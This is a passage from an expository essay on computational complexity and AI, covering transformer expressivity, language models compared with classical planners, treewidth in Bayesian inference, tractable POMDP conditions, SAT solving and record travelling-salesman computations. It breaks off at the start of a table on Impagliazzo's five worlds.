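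van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will always expose them, because they must be wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece can't help, since assembling the pieces would then have to be intractable.

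Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof begins with the distribution of human behaviour, but its reduction gives the learning method an arbitrary distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's samples. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method learns every such distribution, which researchers already knew.

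If the argument worked, it would also show that tasks machines have already learned are intractable to learn. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, would leave the mathematics unchanged. But neural networks learned to classify those photographs well over a decade ago. The same argument would also prove that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

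Guerzhoy considers some ways to repair the proof. One could point out that its distributions aren't completely arbitrary, because a fast program has to generate them. But this still allows distributions based on cryptographic hash functions, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. One could also argue that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts, because people can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do this with pen and paper. If the data include what they write down along the way, learning may become much easier, and if the data leave it out, the learning problem is no longer a natural one. A successful proof would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for the built-in biases that make real learning methods work better on some kinds of data than on others.

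Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof. Human behaviour is one highly structured distribution, and a worst-case theorem about all distributions doesn't show that this one is hard. Language models are an even more direct example than ImageNet. If the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote, these models do far better than random choice, and the theorem's standard is only to beat random choice. But predicting text is only part of human cognition, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning the rest is tractable.

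### What a language model can compute

Even if training finds the best possible settings, how much the finished system can compute when it acts still limits it. Current language models are transformers, networks that read a text and produce the next token (a word or part of a word). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through it can do very many operations in parallel but only a few steps in sequence.

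Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups n times. One can track the ball by following the swaps in order and remembering only its current position. A transformer that has to answer at once probably can't do this for every n, because the number of sequential steps grows while the number of layers stays fixed. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a single pass can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Tracking the ball is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a class that theorists believe is larger.

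The model does better if it can write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate tokens that it reads back as it goes. In the cup problem it can write the ball's position after each swap. Each pass then only needs the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the model gains from chains of different lengths:

| Length of the chain, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
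|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of memory |
| About n tokens | Everything a finite automaton can do, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row combines two arguments. A transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per step, recording what the machine writes and where it moves. To read a memory cell, it looks back to the last time the machine wrote there. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer. Each of the t passes takes time roughly proportional to the length of the text so far, so the total time is roughly (n + t)², which is polynomial if t is.

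The theorem somewhat idealizes real models by allowing the precision of the network's numbers to grow slowly with the length of the text. The imitation of Turing machines also uses slightly modified versions of standard components, but the upper limits hold with or without these modifications. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists similar results, including proofs that transformers with unlimited chains can imitate any Turing machine. This ability still doesn't let them solve undecidable problems.

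A longer chain of thought adds computation one step at a time, which keeps the model within the ordinary complexity classes. No transformer with polynomially long chains can solve every instance of an EXPTIME-complete problem. (This is proven for models that choose their tokens deterministically, and very probably true of those that choose them at random.) Suppose each token carries out one step of some method, and the model may write 65,536 tokens. A method that takes 2^n steps can then handle problems up to size 16, and one that takes n³ steps, up to size 40. With ten times as many tokens, the limits are 19 and 86.

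These theorems prove that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that training will find them. A transformer with a chain of thought could compute the rule for the two doors, since anyone with the key can compute it in polynomial time. But no feasible training on the robot's experience would lead to the settings that compute it.

### Long answers and hard problems

People often test these limits by giving models larger and larger versions of a puzzle. A popular choice is the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models solved the puzzle with few discs but failed completely with more. Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that the larger towers required answers longer than the models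 could write, and that models could still write a short program that printed the right moves.

The critics are right that the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of intractability. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 moves and twenty take over a million. But each move is easy to find, and the complete method takes a few lines of code. A model that gets each move right with probability 99.99% completes the ten-disc puzzle 90% of the time, but the fifteen-disc puzzle, with 32,767 moves, only 4% of the time. Its failures would show that it makes slips in long calculations, which matters in practice but isn't what the hardness theorems are about.

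A better test would use problems whose answers are short but hard to find. For example, a solution to a formula with 1,000 variables is only 1,000 bits long and is easy to check.

Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete for the usual formal systems, if n counts towards the size of the instance. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof line by line in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because we can turn any Boolean formula into the statement that the formula has a solution. If it has one, we can prove the statement briefly by writing down the solution and checking each clause. If it doesn't, there is no proof, assuming the system proves only true statements. So a polynomial-time method that always found short proofs when they exist would show that P = NP. Without a limit on the length of the proof, the problem is undecidable.

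A system that proves many difficult theorems wouldn't contradict the intractability results. Mathematicians care about a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and these often resemble statements already proved. Such a system would be evidence that training can find useful structure in that fraction. Estimating how much would also require counting the system's failed attempts.

### Language models against planning programs

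In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on much larger planning tasks than most earlier studies had used. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The tasks in Blocksworld, which involve rearranging stacks of blocks, had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench, a common benchmark.

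The models had no tools and had to write out the whole plan, which a separate program checked step by step. Any valid plan counted, however long. Corrêa and colleagues compared the models with three classical planners, which are programs that search for plans. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The researchers also tested a version of the tasks in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names. This didn't affect the planners, which don't use the meanings of names.

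| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores far higher than GPT-3.5, and memory of familiar puzzles doesn't explain all of the improvement. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains despite the random names. In the other four, which it never recognized, the random names lowered its score by only seven tasks in total.

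The models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Spanner, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, and the best planner solved 38. In Blocksworld, it solved 34, and the best planner solved 29. It usually put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This method always works and takes little computation, whereas finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes that is PSPACE-complete on boards of any size, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 tasks, compared with 22 for the best planner.

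But worst-case complexity explains only some of the pattern. In Miconic, a lift must take passengers to their floors, and it can always do so by carrying them one at a time. All three planners solved every Miconic task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36.

Corrêa and colleagues stress how much computation the models use. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues also say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding a shortest plan.

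A smaller experiment in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and two planners, OPTIC and Fast Downward, 48 tasks from the Blocksworld domain and 48 from the Grippers domain, with a limit of 300 seconds per task. GPT-5.2 solved all 96, in about 102 seconds on average, while OPTIC solved 53 and Fast Downward solved 20. The experimenters chose tasks that would strain the planners, so the gap is weak evidence about planning tasks in general. GPT-5.2's running time stayed about the same as the tasks grew, which suggests that it was following a simple routine rather than searching through an exponentially growing number of plans.

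A language model can also hand the search over to a separate planning program. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models in a system that expresses each task in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, the system raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 77% to 92%. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially, reaching 100% on three of the four sets. Gemini-3-flash already solved about 97% by itself, and the system made almost no difference. Success with a planner shows that the model can describe the problem correctly, but the planner is subject to the same hardness results.

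Alternatively, the model can write a program for a whole domain, which then solves each task without the model's help. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compared such programs with classical planners, including LAMA, on ten domains and found them competitive on the easy ones. Programs that chose actions directly were faster on simple problems, while those that guided a search solved more complex ones. Advance computation is most useful here because the model does the work once for all later tasks. For Blocksworld, a model can write a short, fast program that always finds a plan. For Sokoban on boards of any size, neither a model nor a human programmer can write a program that always finds a plan in polynomial time, unless P = PSPACE.

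## Which kinds of structure make planning and inference tractable?

The hardness proofs rely on specially built instances, such as networks that encode tangled formulas and POMDPs that never show the agent which clause it has drawn. Several conditions exclude such instances and allow much faster algorithms. The best-known condition for inference concerns the shape of the network, while the conditions for planning concern what the sensors reveal, how many beliefs the agent can reach, and how far ahead it has to look.

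### Summing out one fact at a time

Suppose pallets come and go in the warehouse aisle. If the aisle is blocked now, there is a 70% chance it will be blocked in an hour. If it is clear now, the chance is 20%. The aisle is clear now, and we want the probability that it will be blocked in three hours.

The direct method adds one product for each way the two hours in between could go: 0.128 + 0.112 + 0.012 + 0.098 = 0.35. A forecast a hundred hours ahead would need 2^99 products, or about 6 × 10^29. We can instead calculate the probability one hour at a time. The probability of a blocked aisle is 20% after one hour, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30% after two, and 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35% after three. Forecasting a hundred hours ahead this way takes about 400 multiplications.

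The saving comes from the rule that ac + bc = (a + b)c. The 2^99 products share most of their factors, so we can add up everything that might have happened in one hour before multiplying by what comes next. Once we have the two probabilities for hour two, we no longer need the ones for hour one.

The same method works on any network. To sum out a fact, we multiply all the tables that include it, add over its possible values, and store the result as a new table over the other facts involved. The new table covers only one fact in a chain but may cover many in a tangled network, and a table over k yes/no facts has 2^k entries.

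The order in which facts are summed out also affects the size of the tables. Suppose a power cut can stop any of thirty machines, each independently of the rest. Summing out the power cut first creates a table over all thirty machines, with more than a billion entries, whereas summing out the machines first never requires a table over more than two facts.

Treewidth is calculated from a graph that has a line between any two facts that an arrow connects, and between any two facts that directly influence the same third fact. Summing out a fact removes it from the graph and joins all its remaining neighbours to one another. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours that any fact has when it is summed out, under the best order, which is the one that keeps this number smallest. A chain has treewidth 1, and so does the power-cut network. The network for the robot's camera has treewidth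 2, because pallets and a dirty lens both influence the reading.

Exact inference in a Bayesian network takes time exponential only in the network's treewidth and linear in its size, as *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) explains. If 1,000 facts form a grid 5 wide and 200 long, with links only between neighbours, the treewidth is about 5 and the largest tables have about 64 entries. Arranging about the same number of facts in a 32 × 32 grid raises the treewidth to about 32 and the size of the largest tables to about 8.6 billion entries.

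Engineers who build Bayesian networks often try to give each fact few parents. This helps, because a fact with twenty parents makes the treewidth at least 20. But it isn't enough to make inference tractable, since inference is still intractable in the networks that encode formulas, where no fact has more than two parents.

### Is low treewidth necessary?

Kwisthout and colleagues prove that bounded treewidth is nearly necessary for efficient inference in Bayesian networks, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. The ETH states that, for some constant c above 1, deciding whether a formula with n variables and three conditions per clause is satisfiable takes at least c^n steps in the worst case. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would still be true if the best algorithm took 2^√n steps.

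Under the ETH, if the treewidth w of a family of network shapes grows without limit, no algorithm can handle every network with these shapes in polynomial time. The running time is at least the network's size raised to a power that grows roughly like w/log w, only slightly slower than w.

The proof translates constraint problems, such as colouring a map, into networks much as formulas are translated. Dániel Marx had already proved a bound of this kind for constraint problems, and it carries over to networks only if the translation doesn't raise the treewidth by much. Joining all the constraints in a single "and" node would raise it enormously, so Kwisthout and colleagues add many small "and" nodes, arranged to follow the constraint problem's structure.

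The theorem covers algorithms that must accept any probabilities on a given shape of network, but particular probabilities can make inference easy even when the network has a large treewidth. For example, if every node is either a fair coin or a check on whether an odd number of its parents are true, a computer can find any node's probability by solving linear equations. Kwisthout and colleagues also acknowledge that other properties of a graph might make particular classes of instances tractable.

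Inference probably requires a lot of memory as well as time when treewidth is high. Results in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) suggest that, if a recent conjecture is true, deterministic inference algorithms need memory exponential in the treewidth.

Low treewidth doesn't make every question about a network easy. The technician who wanted the most probable combination of broken parts had to search through combinations as well as add up probabilities. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) notes that both tasks must be tractable. They are if the treewidth is small, each fact has few possible values, and the best combination is highly probable. The last condition helps because the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 100%. If the best one is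 at least 10% probable, the technician can decide on the parts one by one and drop every partial combination below 10%. At most ten survive at each stage, so fifty parts take at most 1,000 probability calculations instead of 2^50.

### Readings that carry some information

Golowich and colleagues point out that the simpler POMDPs the 1987 paper uses to prove NP-hardness give the agent no observations of the hidden state. They therefore ask what happens if every observation must be at least somewhat informative.

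Let b and b′ be two beliefs about the state. The distance between them, ‖b − b′‖, is the sum over all states of the difference in probability. It is 0 if the beliefs are the same and 2 if they have no state in common. Each belief also implies a probability for each possible reading, and we can write these predictions as Ob and Ob′. The POMDP is γ-observable if every pair of beliefs satisfies

‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ × ‖b − b′‖.

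Suppose one robot is certain that the aisle is clear, and another is certain that it is blocked. Their beliefs are 2 apart. The first expects the camera to read "clear" 80% of the time and the second expects 20%, so their predictions are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 apart. The camera therefore has γ = 1.2/2 = 0.6. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2, and a broken sensor whose readings don't depend on the state has γ = 0.

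Observability reduces the influence of old beliefs. Suppose the aisle is clear and stays clear. One robot knows this, another starts at 50%, and both see the same readings from the camera, which is right 80% of the time. After one reading, the second robot's probability of "clear" is 80% if the camera was right and 20% if it was wrong. That averages 68%, so the average gap between the robots falls from 50 points to 32. It falls to 24 after two readings and 3 after ten. One misleading reading can widen the gap, but as long as the beliefs differ, they imply different probabilities for the next reading, and on average the evidence favours the correct belief. A change in the state between readings can't widen the gap, because both robots apply the same transition probabilities.

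An agent can therefore assume it knew nothing about the state t steps ago, update on the last t actions and readings, and still get nearly the right belief. The planner then needs a value only for each possible window of t steps, not for each complete history, and it can work backwards from the end as it would for an MDP.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had introduced the condition in 2007 and shown that errors fade, but only slowly enough that the window might have to be longer than the whole task. Golowich and colleagues prove that errors shrink exponentially. With S states, A actions, O possible readings and H steps, they find a policy within ε of the best in time

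H × (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant. For any fixed γ, this is quasipolynomial.

In its simplest form, the result is that the expected distance between the true and the approximate belief after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)^t × S, where S is the number of states. With γ = 1/2 and 1,000 states, this bound falls below 0.01 after about 180 steps. A million states would require only about 107 more steps.

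However, the figure of 180 steps is only illustrative. In the full proof, the factor per step is 1 − γ⁴/2^40, which gives about 200 trillion steps. Most sensors probably need far fewer, as the robot's camera did. But even a window of 180 steps is impractical, because with 1,000 possible readings and two actions it could hold about 10^594 different sequences. The theorem is important because it shows that the computation needn't grow exponentially, but nobody could run the algorithm on a problem of this size.

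Golowich and colleagues also prove that, under the ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm exists even when γ is a fixed constant. Their hard POMDP is the earlier hidden-clause game played over many rounds, with the agent setting all the variables. Each reading now reveals the complete state with probability γ and is random otherwise.

The agent sets many variables at once, so each round is short. With 200 variables and γ = 1/2, it sets ten variables in each of twenty steps. About once in a million rounds, all twenty readings are random, and the agent has to set the variables without knowing the clause. If the formula has no solution, the agent may fail in such a round, and over enough rounds it is likely to. For a formula with n variables, the size K of the whole POMDP is roughly 2^√n (ignoring constants in the exponent), so K^(log K) is about 2^n. An algorithm much faster than quasipolynomial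 would therefore solve satisfiability faster than is possible under the ETH.

A sensor that can tell any two individual states apart isn't enough to make planning tractable. Suppose a machine has one of four faults, and the fault lights one of four lamps. Fault A lights lamp 1 or 2, B lights 3 or 4, C lights 1 or 3, and D lights 2 or 4, with equal probability. Any two faults give the lamps clearly different probabilities. But someone evenly split between A and B expects all four lamps equally often, and so does someone evenly split between C and D. The lamp can't show which of them is right, so γ = 0. Golowich and colleagues show that if a sensor only has to separate individual states, planning again takes time exponential in some power of the instance's size, assuming the ETH.

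### When one reading allows a good guess

Observability requires at least as many possible readings as states. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu propose a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly randomized, correctly identifies the current state from the latest reading alone with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is.

| Sensor | γ (observability) | ρ (decodability) |
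|---|---|---|
| Robot's camera, two states | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True state half the time, otherwise a random one | 1/2 | Just over 1/2 |
| The four faults and four lamps | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 states, each reading fits exactly two | 0 | 1/2 |
| No sensor, S states | 0 | 1/S |

In the lamp example, each reading fits two faults, so picking one of the two at random is right half the time. More generally, if every reading leaves at most m candidate states, ρ is at least 1/m.

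A correct guess of the state makes everything before it irrelevant, because the future depends only on the state at that moment and on what happens afterwards. The agent never finds out which guesses were correct, but if each has at least a 1/2 chance of being correct, the chance that twenty in a row are wrong is at most about one in a million. The agent can therefore store its recent actions, readings and guesses, along with a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. For each of those times, it can calculate the belief it would hold if it started from the state it guessed then. Its actual belief is close to the average of these beliefs, weighted by the stored probabilities.

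This doesn't require old beliefs to fade, because the stored probabilities can still reflect the distant past. Dobson and colleagues give an example in which two beliefs take a number of steps proportional to the number of states to come together, although planning is still possible in quasipolynomial time. (They disclose that ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a special case, which they then generalized.)

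The algorithm needs a window of (2/ρ) × ln(4H²/ε) steps, rounded up. If ρ = 1/2, the agent acts for H = 100 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and a total loss of ε = 1 is acceptable, the window is 43 steps long. This formula has no huge hidden constant, but the planner still has to consider every possible content of its memory. With ten states, ten actions and ten readings, the bound on the number of possible contents is about 10^384, which is more than the 10^198 possible histories. The bound is smaller than the number of histories only on longer tasks. At 1,000 steps, it is about 10^667, compared with 10^1998 histories.

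Decodability is a strictly weaker condition than observability. Every γ-observable POMDP is decodable, with ρ at least γ²/9, but the lamps are decodable without being observable. The lower bound from the ETH still applies to decodable POMDPs, because the hard POMDPs in that proof are decodable.

Decodability is also easier to check. A linear programme can find the best guessing rule in polynomial time. It chooses the probability of guessing each state after each reading, so as to maximize the lowest success rate across the states. Finding the best γ is NP-hard, because doing so would also solve a hard problem about cutting a network into two parts with few links between them.

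But decodability still requires an informative sensor. The success rates for all S states add up to at most O, the number of possible readings, so ρ is at most O/S. With 1,000 states and a camera that reports only "clear" or "blocked", ρ is at most 0.002. The exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ, so the bound is of little use when ρ is this small.

### Few reachable beliefs

A POMDP can also be easy because a few beliefs approximate all those the agent can reach. In an aisle that doesn't change, the warehouse robot's belief depends only on the number of "clear" readings minus the number of "blocked" ones. When that difference reaches 4 in either direction, the robot is more than 99.6% certain, so the nine beliefs for differences from −4 to 4 approximate every belief it could reach to within half a percentage point.

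Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, call the number of points needed for such an approximation the covering number. They prove that an approximately optimal policy can be computed in time polynomial in the covering number of the beliefs that the agent can reach from its starting point. They did this partly to explain why planners that sample beliefs had been surprisingly successful. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports experiments on several small benchmarks in which the covering number measured difficulty far better than the number of states did.

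Planning can be hard even when the *optimal* policy reaches few beliefs. If the robot's camera is broken, each policy gives it just one belief per step, but finding the best list of actions is still NP-hard. Hsu and colleagues prove that approximate planning is also NP-hard under this weaker condition, but takes polynomial time if the planner is given a suitable set of beliefs to plan with.

Several features keep the covering number small. For example, some parts of the state may be fully visible, or the agent may consider only a few states possible at any time. A robot that always knows its own position has to track uncertainty only about other things. But each separate uncertainty multiplies the number of possible combinations of beliefs. If there are thirty aisles and the robot could have any of the nine beliefs about each, there are 9^30, or about 4 × 10^28, combinations.

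Good sensors don't guarantee a small covering number either. Golowich and colleagues give an observable POMDP in which any set of points that approximates every reachable belief must be exponentially large. Their algorithm avoids this problem because its approximate beliefs need to be close to the true beliefs only on average.

### Sampling possible futures

All these methods depend in some way on the number of states or beliefs. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed in 1999 that a planner for an MDP can avoid this dependence if it has a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and draws a random next state and reward. The planner simulates each action a fixed number of times from the current state, then repeats this from each resulting state down to a chosen depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and choosing the action with the highest average.

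The number of samples needed for a good average doesn't depend on how many next states are possible, just as an opinion poll doesn't need to grow with the population. With three actions and 100 samples of each, looking three steps ahead takes 300^3 = 27 million simulated moves, whether the world has a thousand states or 10^30. But five steps take 2.4 trillion, and ten steps take 6 × 10^24, or about 190 million years at a billion moves per second. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that the number of simulated moves must grow exponentially with depth for any planner that can get information about the world only from a simulator.

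David Silver and Joel Veness applied sampling to POMDPs in 2010 with a planner called POMCP. It represents a belief as a collection of possible states and starts each simulation from one of them. It runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far. They tested it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, where the player gets only clues about where the ghosts are.

POMCP approaches the best policy with unlimited simulations, but this doesn't establish how many are enough. Dobson and colleagues cite it among planners that lack either a guarantee of quality or a guarantee of avoiding exponential time.

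POMCP can also have trouble updating its beliefs, because it discards every simulated outcome that doesn't match the real sensor reading. As with the doctor's ten findings, this takes a very long time when the evidence is improbable. Sampling therefore handles a huge number of states much better than a huge number of possible sensor readings, such as those from a camera.

### Worlds with many facts

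The planning bounds that depend on S have the same weakness as ordinary dynamic programming, because they grow with the number of individual states. A problem described by 100 yes/no facts has 2^100 states, or about 10^30. A running time of K^(log₂ K), which is quasipolynomial in K, becomes 2^10,000 when K = 2^100.

The conditions on sensors also become much harder to meet. Suppose each of 100 facts has its own sensor, which is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A guess about the complete state has to get all 100 facts right, and the probability of that is 0.8^100, or about one in 5 billion, so ρ is tiny. If the sensors were right 99.9% of the time, ρ would be about 0.9, but the planner would still face 2^100 states.

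Low treewidth can also disappear over time. Suppose the 100 facts stand in a row, and each one's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its neighbours. The links are sparse at any moment, but over 100 steps the network forms a 100 × 100 grid, with a treewidth of at least 100. Beliefs about each fact gradually come to depend on beliefs about all the others, and an agent that tracks its exact belief may have to record these dependencies.

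Sampling avoids enumerating the states, but it requires a short horizon. This requirement is consistent with the general hardness theorems for compactly described worlds, whose hard instances require plans with many steps.

### Which conditions real environments meet

Strict observability seems implausible for most agents outside a laboratory. If two states currently give the same readings, γ is 0, even if the difference between them will be obvious in five minutes. A robot can't see what is inside a sealed parcel, and a doctor can't observe a disease that has no symptoms yet. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a multi-step version of the condition would also work.

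Decodability allows for a few hidden facts. If the robot sees everything except whether one closed room is occupied, it can guess, and ρ is 1/2. With ten closed rooms, ρ falls to 1/1,024. Other agents make this worse because their knowledge and intentions are also hidden, and they may have reasons to conceal them.

On the other hand, Golowich and colleagues stress that designers can often get more informative readings by adding or improving sensors, even though the way a system changes over time is usually fixed. A camera in each of the ten closed rooms would make the robot's planning problem much easier without any other change to the building. Adding sensors works best in places built for machines, such as warehouses and factories.

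Some environments also separate into nearly independent parts. If 100 facts fall into twenty groups of five that don't affect one another, and the rewards and actions separate in the same way, a planner can solve twenty problems with 32 states each instead of one with 2^100. Engineers often design systems this way so that a fault in one part doesn't spread. If the groups are weakly linked, planning for each one separately may give only slightly worse results, but a shared budget or deadline can make all twenty problems depend on one another.

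Short horizons are probably the easiest condition to meet. An agent can look a few steps ahead, act, and plan again from wherever it ends up. This works well when mistakes show up quickly and the agent can correct them, as when a robot steers round a pallet. When an early choice matters only much later, the agent also needs a good estimate of each position's long-run value. A chess program uses such an estimate when it stops searching after a limited number of moves. For arbitrary environments, finding a good estimate can be as hard as the original planning problem.

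## How hard are the instances that arise in practice?

Planning or inference is provably feasible when treewidth is low, sensors are informative or horizons are short. But people also solve huge instances of NP-hard problems without such a guarantee, using methods that take exponential time in the worst case. The longest records of success and failure are for satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem.

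### Learning from dead ends

Engineers use programs called SAT (satisfiability) solvers to check chip designs, find software bugs and make plans. A solver sets one variable at a time, works out which other values that choice forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction.

Suppose a solver has to decide which software packages to install. Package A needs either library X or library Y, and package D is incompatible with both. The solver chooses A, makes twenty unrelated choices, and then tries D. That rules out X and Y, so A can't be installed. A solver that only undoes its latest choice may hit the same conflict again in each of the roughly one million combinations of the twenty unrelated choices. Modern solvers trace the conflict back to its causes and add a new clause, "not both A and D", which rules out a quarter of all combinations. Researchers developed this method, conflict-driven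 clause learning (CDCL), in the late 1990s.

According to *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017), CDCL solvers routinely solve industrial formulas with millions of variables but often struggle with much smaller ones constructed as challenges. One such formula encodes the claim that 21 guests fit into 20 single rooms. It has only 420 variables, one for each pair of guest and room, and it obviously has no solution. But *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) explains that a CDCL solver's work always amounts to a proof by resolution, a simple rule that combines two clauses into one. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs that this formula has no solution grow exponentially with the number of rooms.

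### The difficulty peak

Random formulas can be just as hard. To make a random 3-SAT formula, we build each clause by picking three variables at random and negating each with probability 1/2. In experiments, nearly all large formulas with fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable have a solution, nearly all with more have none, and solving times peak near this ratio.

With few clauses, there are many solutions and the solver soon finds one. With very many clauses, each choice forces many others, so the solver reaches contradictions after a few choices and can abandon whole branches. Near the peak, solutions are rare or absent, but the solver has to make many choices before it detects that a branch has failed.

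The average number of solutions roughly predicts where solutions to random 3-SAT formulas disappear. Each clause rules out one eighth of all settings of the variables, so a formula with n variables and r clauses per variable has 2^n × (7/8)^(rn) solutions on average. This average falls below 1 when r exceeds 5.19. Solutions usually disappear earlier, at 4.27, because a few formulas with a great many solutions raise the average. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 219,000 solutions, although roughly half of these formulas have none.

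Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, for any fixed number of clauses per variable above the threshold, random formulas without solutions almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. A CDCL solver can therefore fail on a random formula with several hundred variables, even though it handles a chip design with a million. Other methods can often find solutions to random formulas with a million variables quite close to the peak, but they can't prove that a formula has no solution.

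### The shortest walk round 81,998 bars

The travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. In 2025, a team solved it for 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the walking time as just over 178 days and the number of possible tours as roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

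Nobody could check so many tours one by one. To prove that a tour is the shortest, the team's programs calculate a length that no tour can be shorter than. They give each link between two stops a number from 0 to 1 for how much the tour uses it. The numbers at each stop must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each stop once. Linear programming then finds the smallest total length these rules allow. Every real tour obeys the same rules, so none can be shorter.

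Suppose two villages have three bars each. Bars in the same village are 1 minute apart, and bars in different villages are 10 minutes apart. The rules so far allow two separate loops with a total of 6 minutes. But a real tour has to travel between the villages and back, so we can add a rule requiring at least two links between them. The smallest total then rises to 24 minutes. A 24-minute tour exists, so we know it is the shortest without comparing all 60 tours.

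Rules like the one about the villages are known as cutting planes. When the program can't find useful new ones, it picks a link and splits the problem in two, one part for tours that use the link and one for tours that don't. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares the effort for several road maps, with computing time converted to years on a single processor core:

| Stops | Solved | Subproblems | Computing time | Elapsed time |
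|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

The Korean tour needed far fewer subproblems because the team spent longer looking for cutting planes and choosing each split. The team acknowledges that it may just have been lucky with this example. Finding the tour was much quicker than proving it optimal. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading program for finding good tours, had a tour of the optimal length the day after he received the data.

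A slightly larger record, with 85,900 points, dates from 2006. The points come from a Bell Laboratories chip design, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) report in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* that the computation took over 136 processor-years. They also published a proof that a separate program can check in about 569 hours.

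But the number of stops is a poor guide to difficulty. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a map of 33,708 places in Burma as unsolved, although the best known tour is within 0.031% of the proven lower bound. Instances that researchers design to be hard are far harder for their size. *Lower Bounds on the Integraliy Ratio of the Subtour LP* (2021) presents some with 52 points that take Concorde, the program behind these records, more than two days. In one case, a small change in how the points were divided among three lines raised the time from under a second to over 1,000 seconds. Among instances of up to 1,000 points in the standard library, the slowest took 129 seconds. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) extrapolates that one of its own instances, with 1,000 points, would take over 10^27 times as long.

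### Hard in the worst case, easy on average?

Hard instances may exist but be rare. Average-case complexity theory studies this possibility. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what anyone had proved. He imagined a teacher who tries to humiliate the young Gauss by setting problems that Gauss can't solve.

| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
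|---|---|---|
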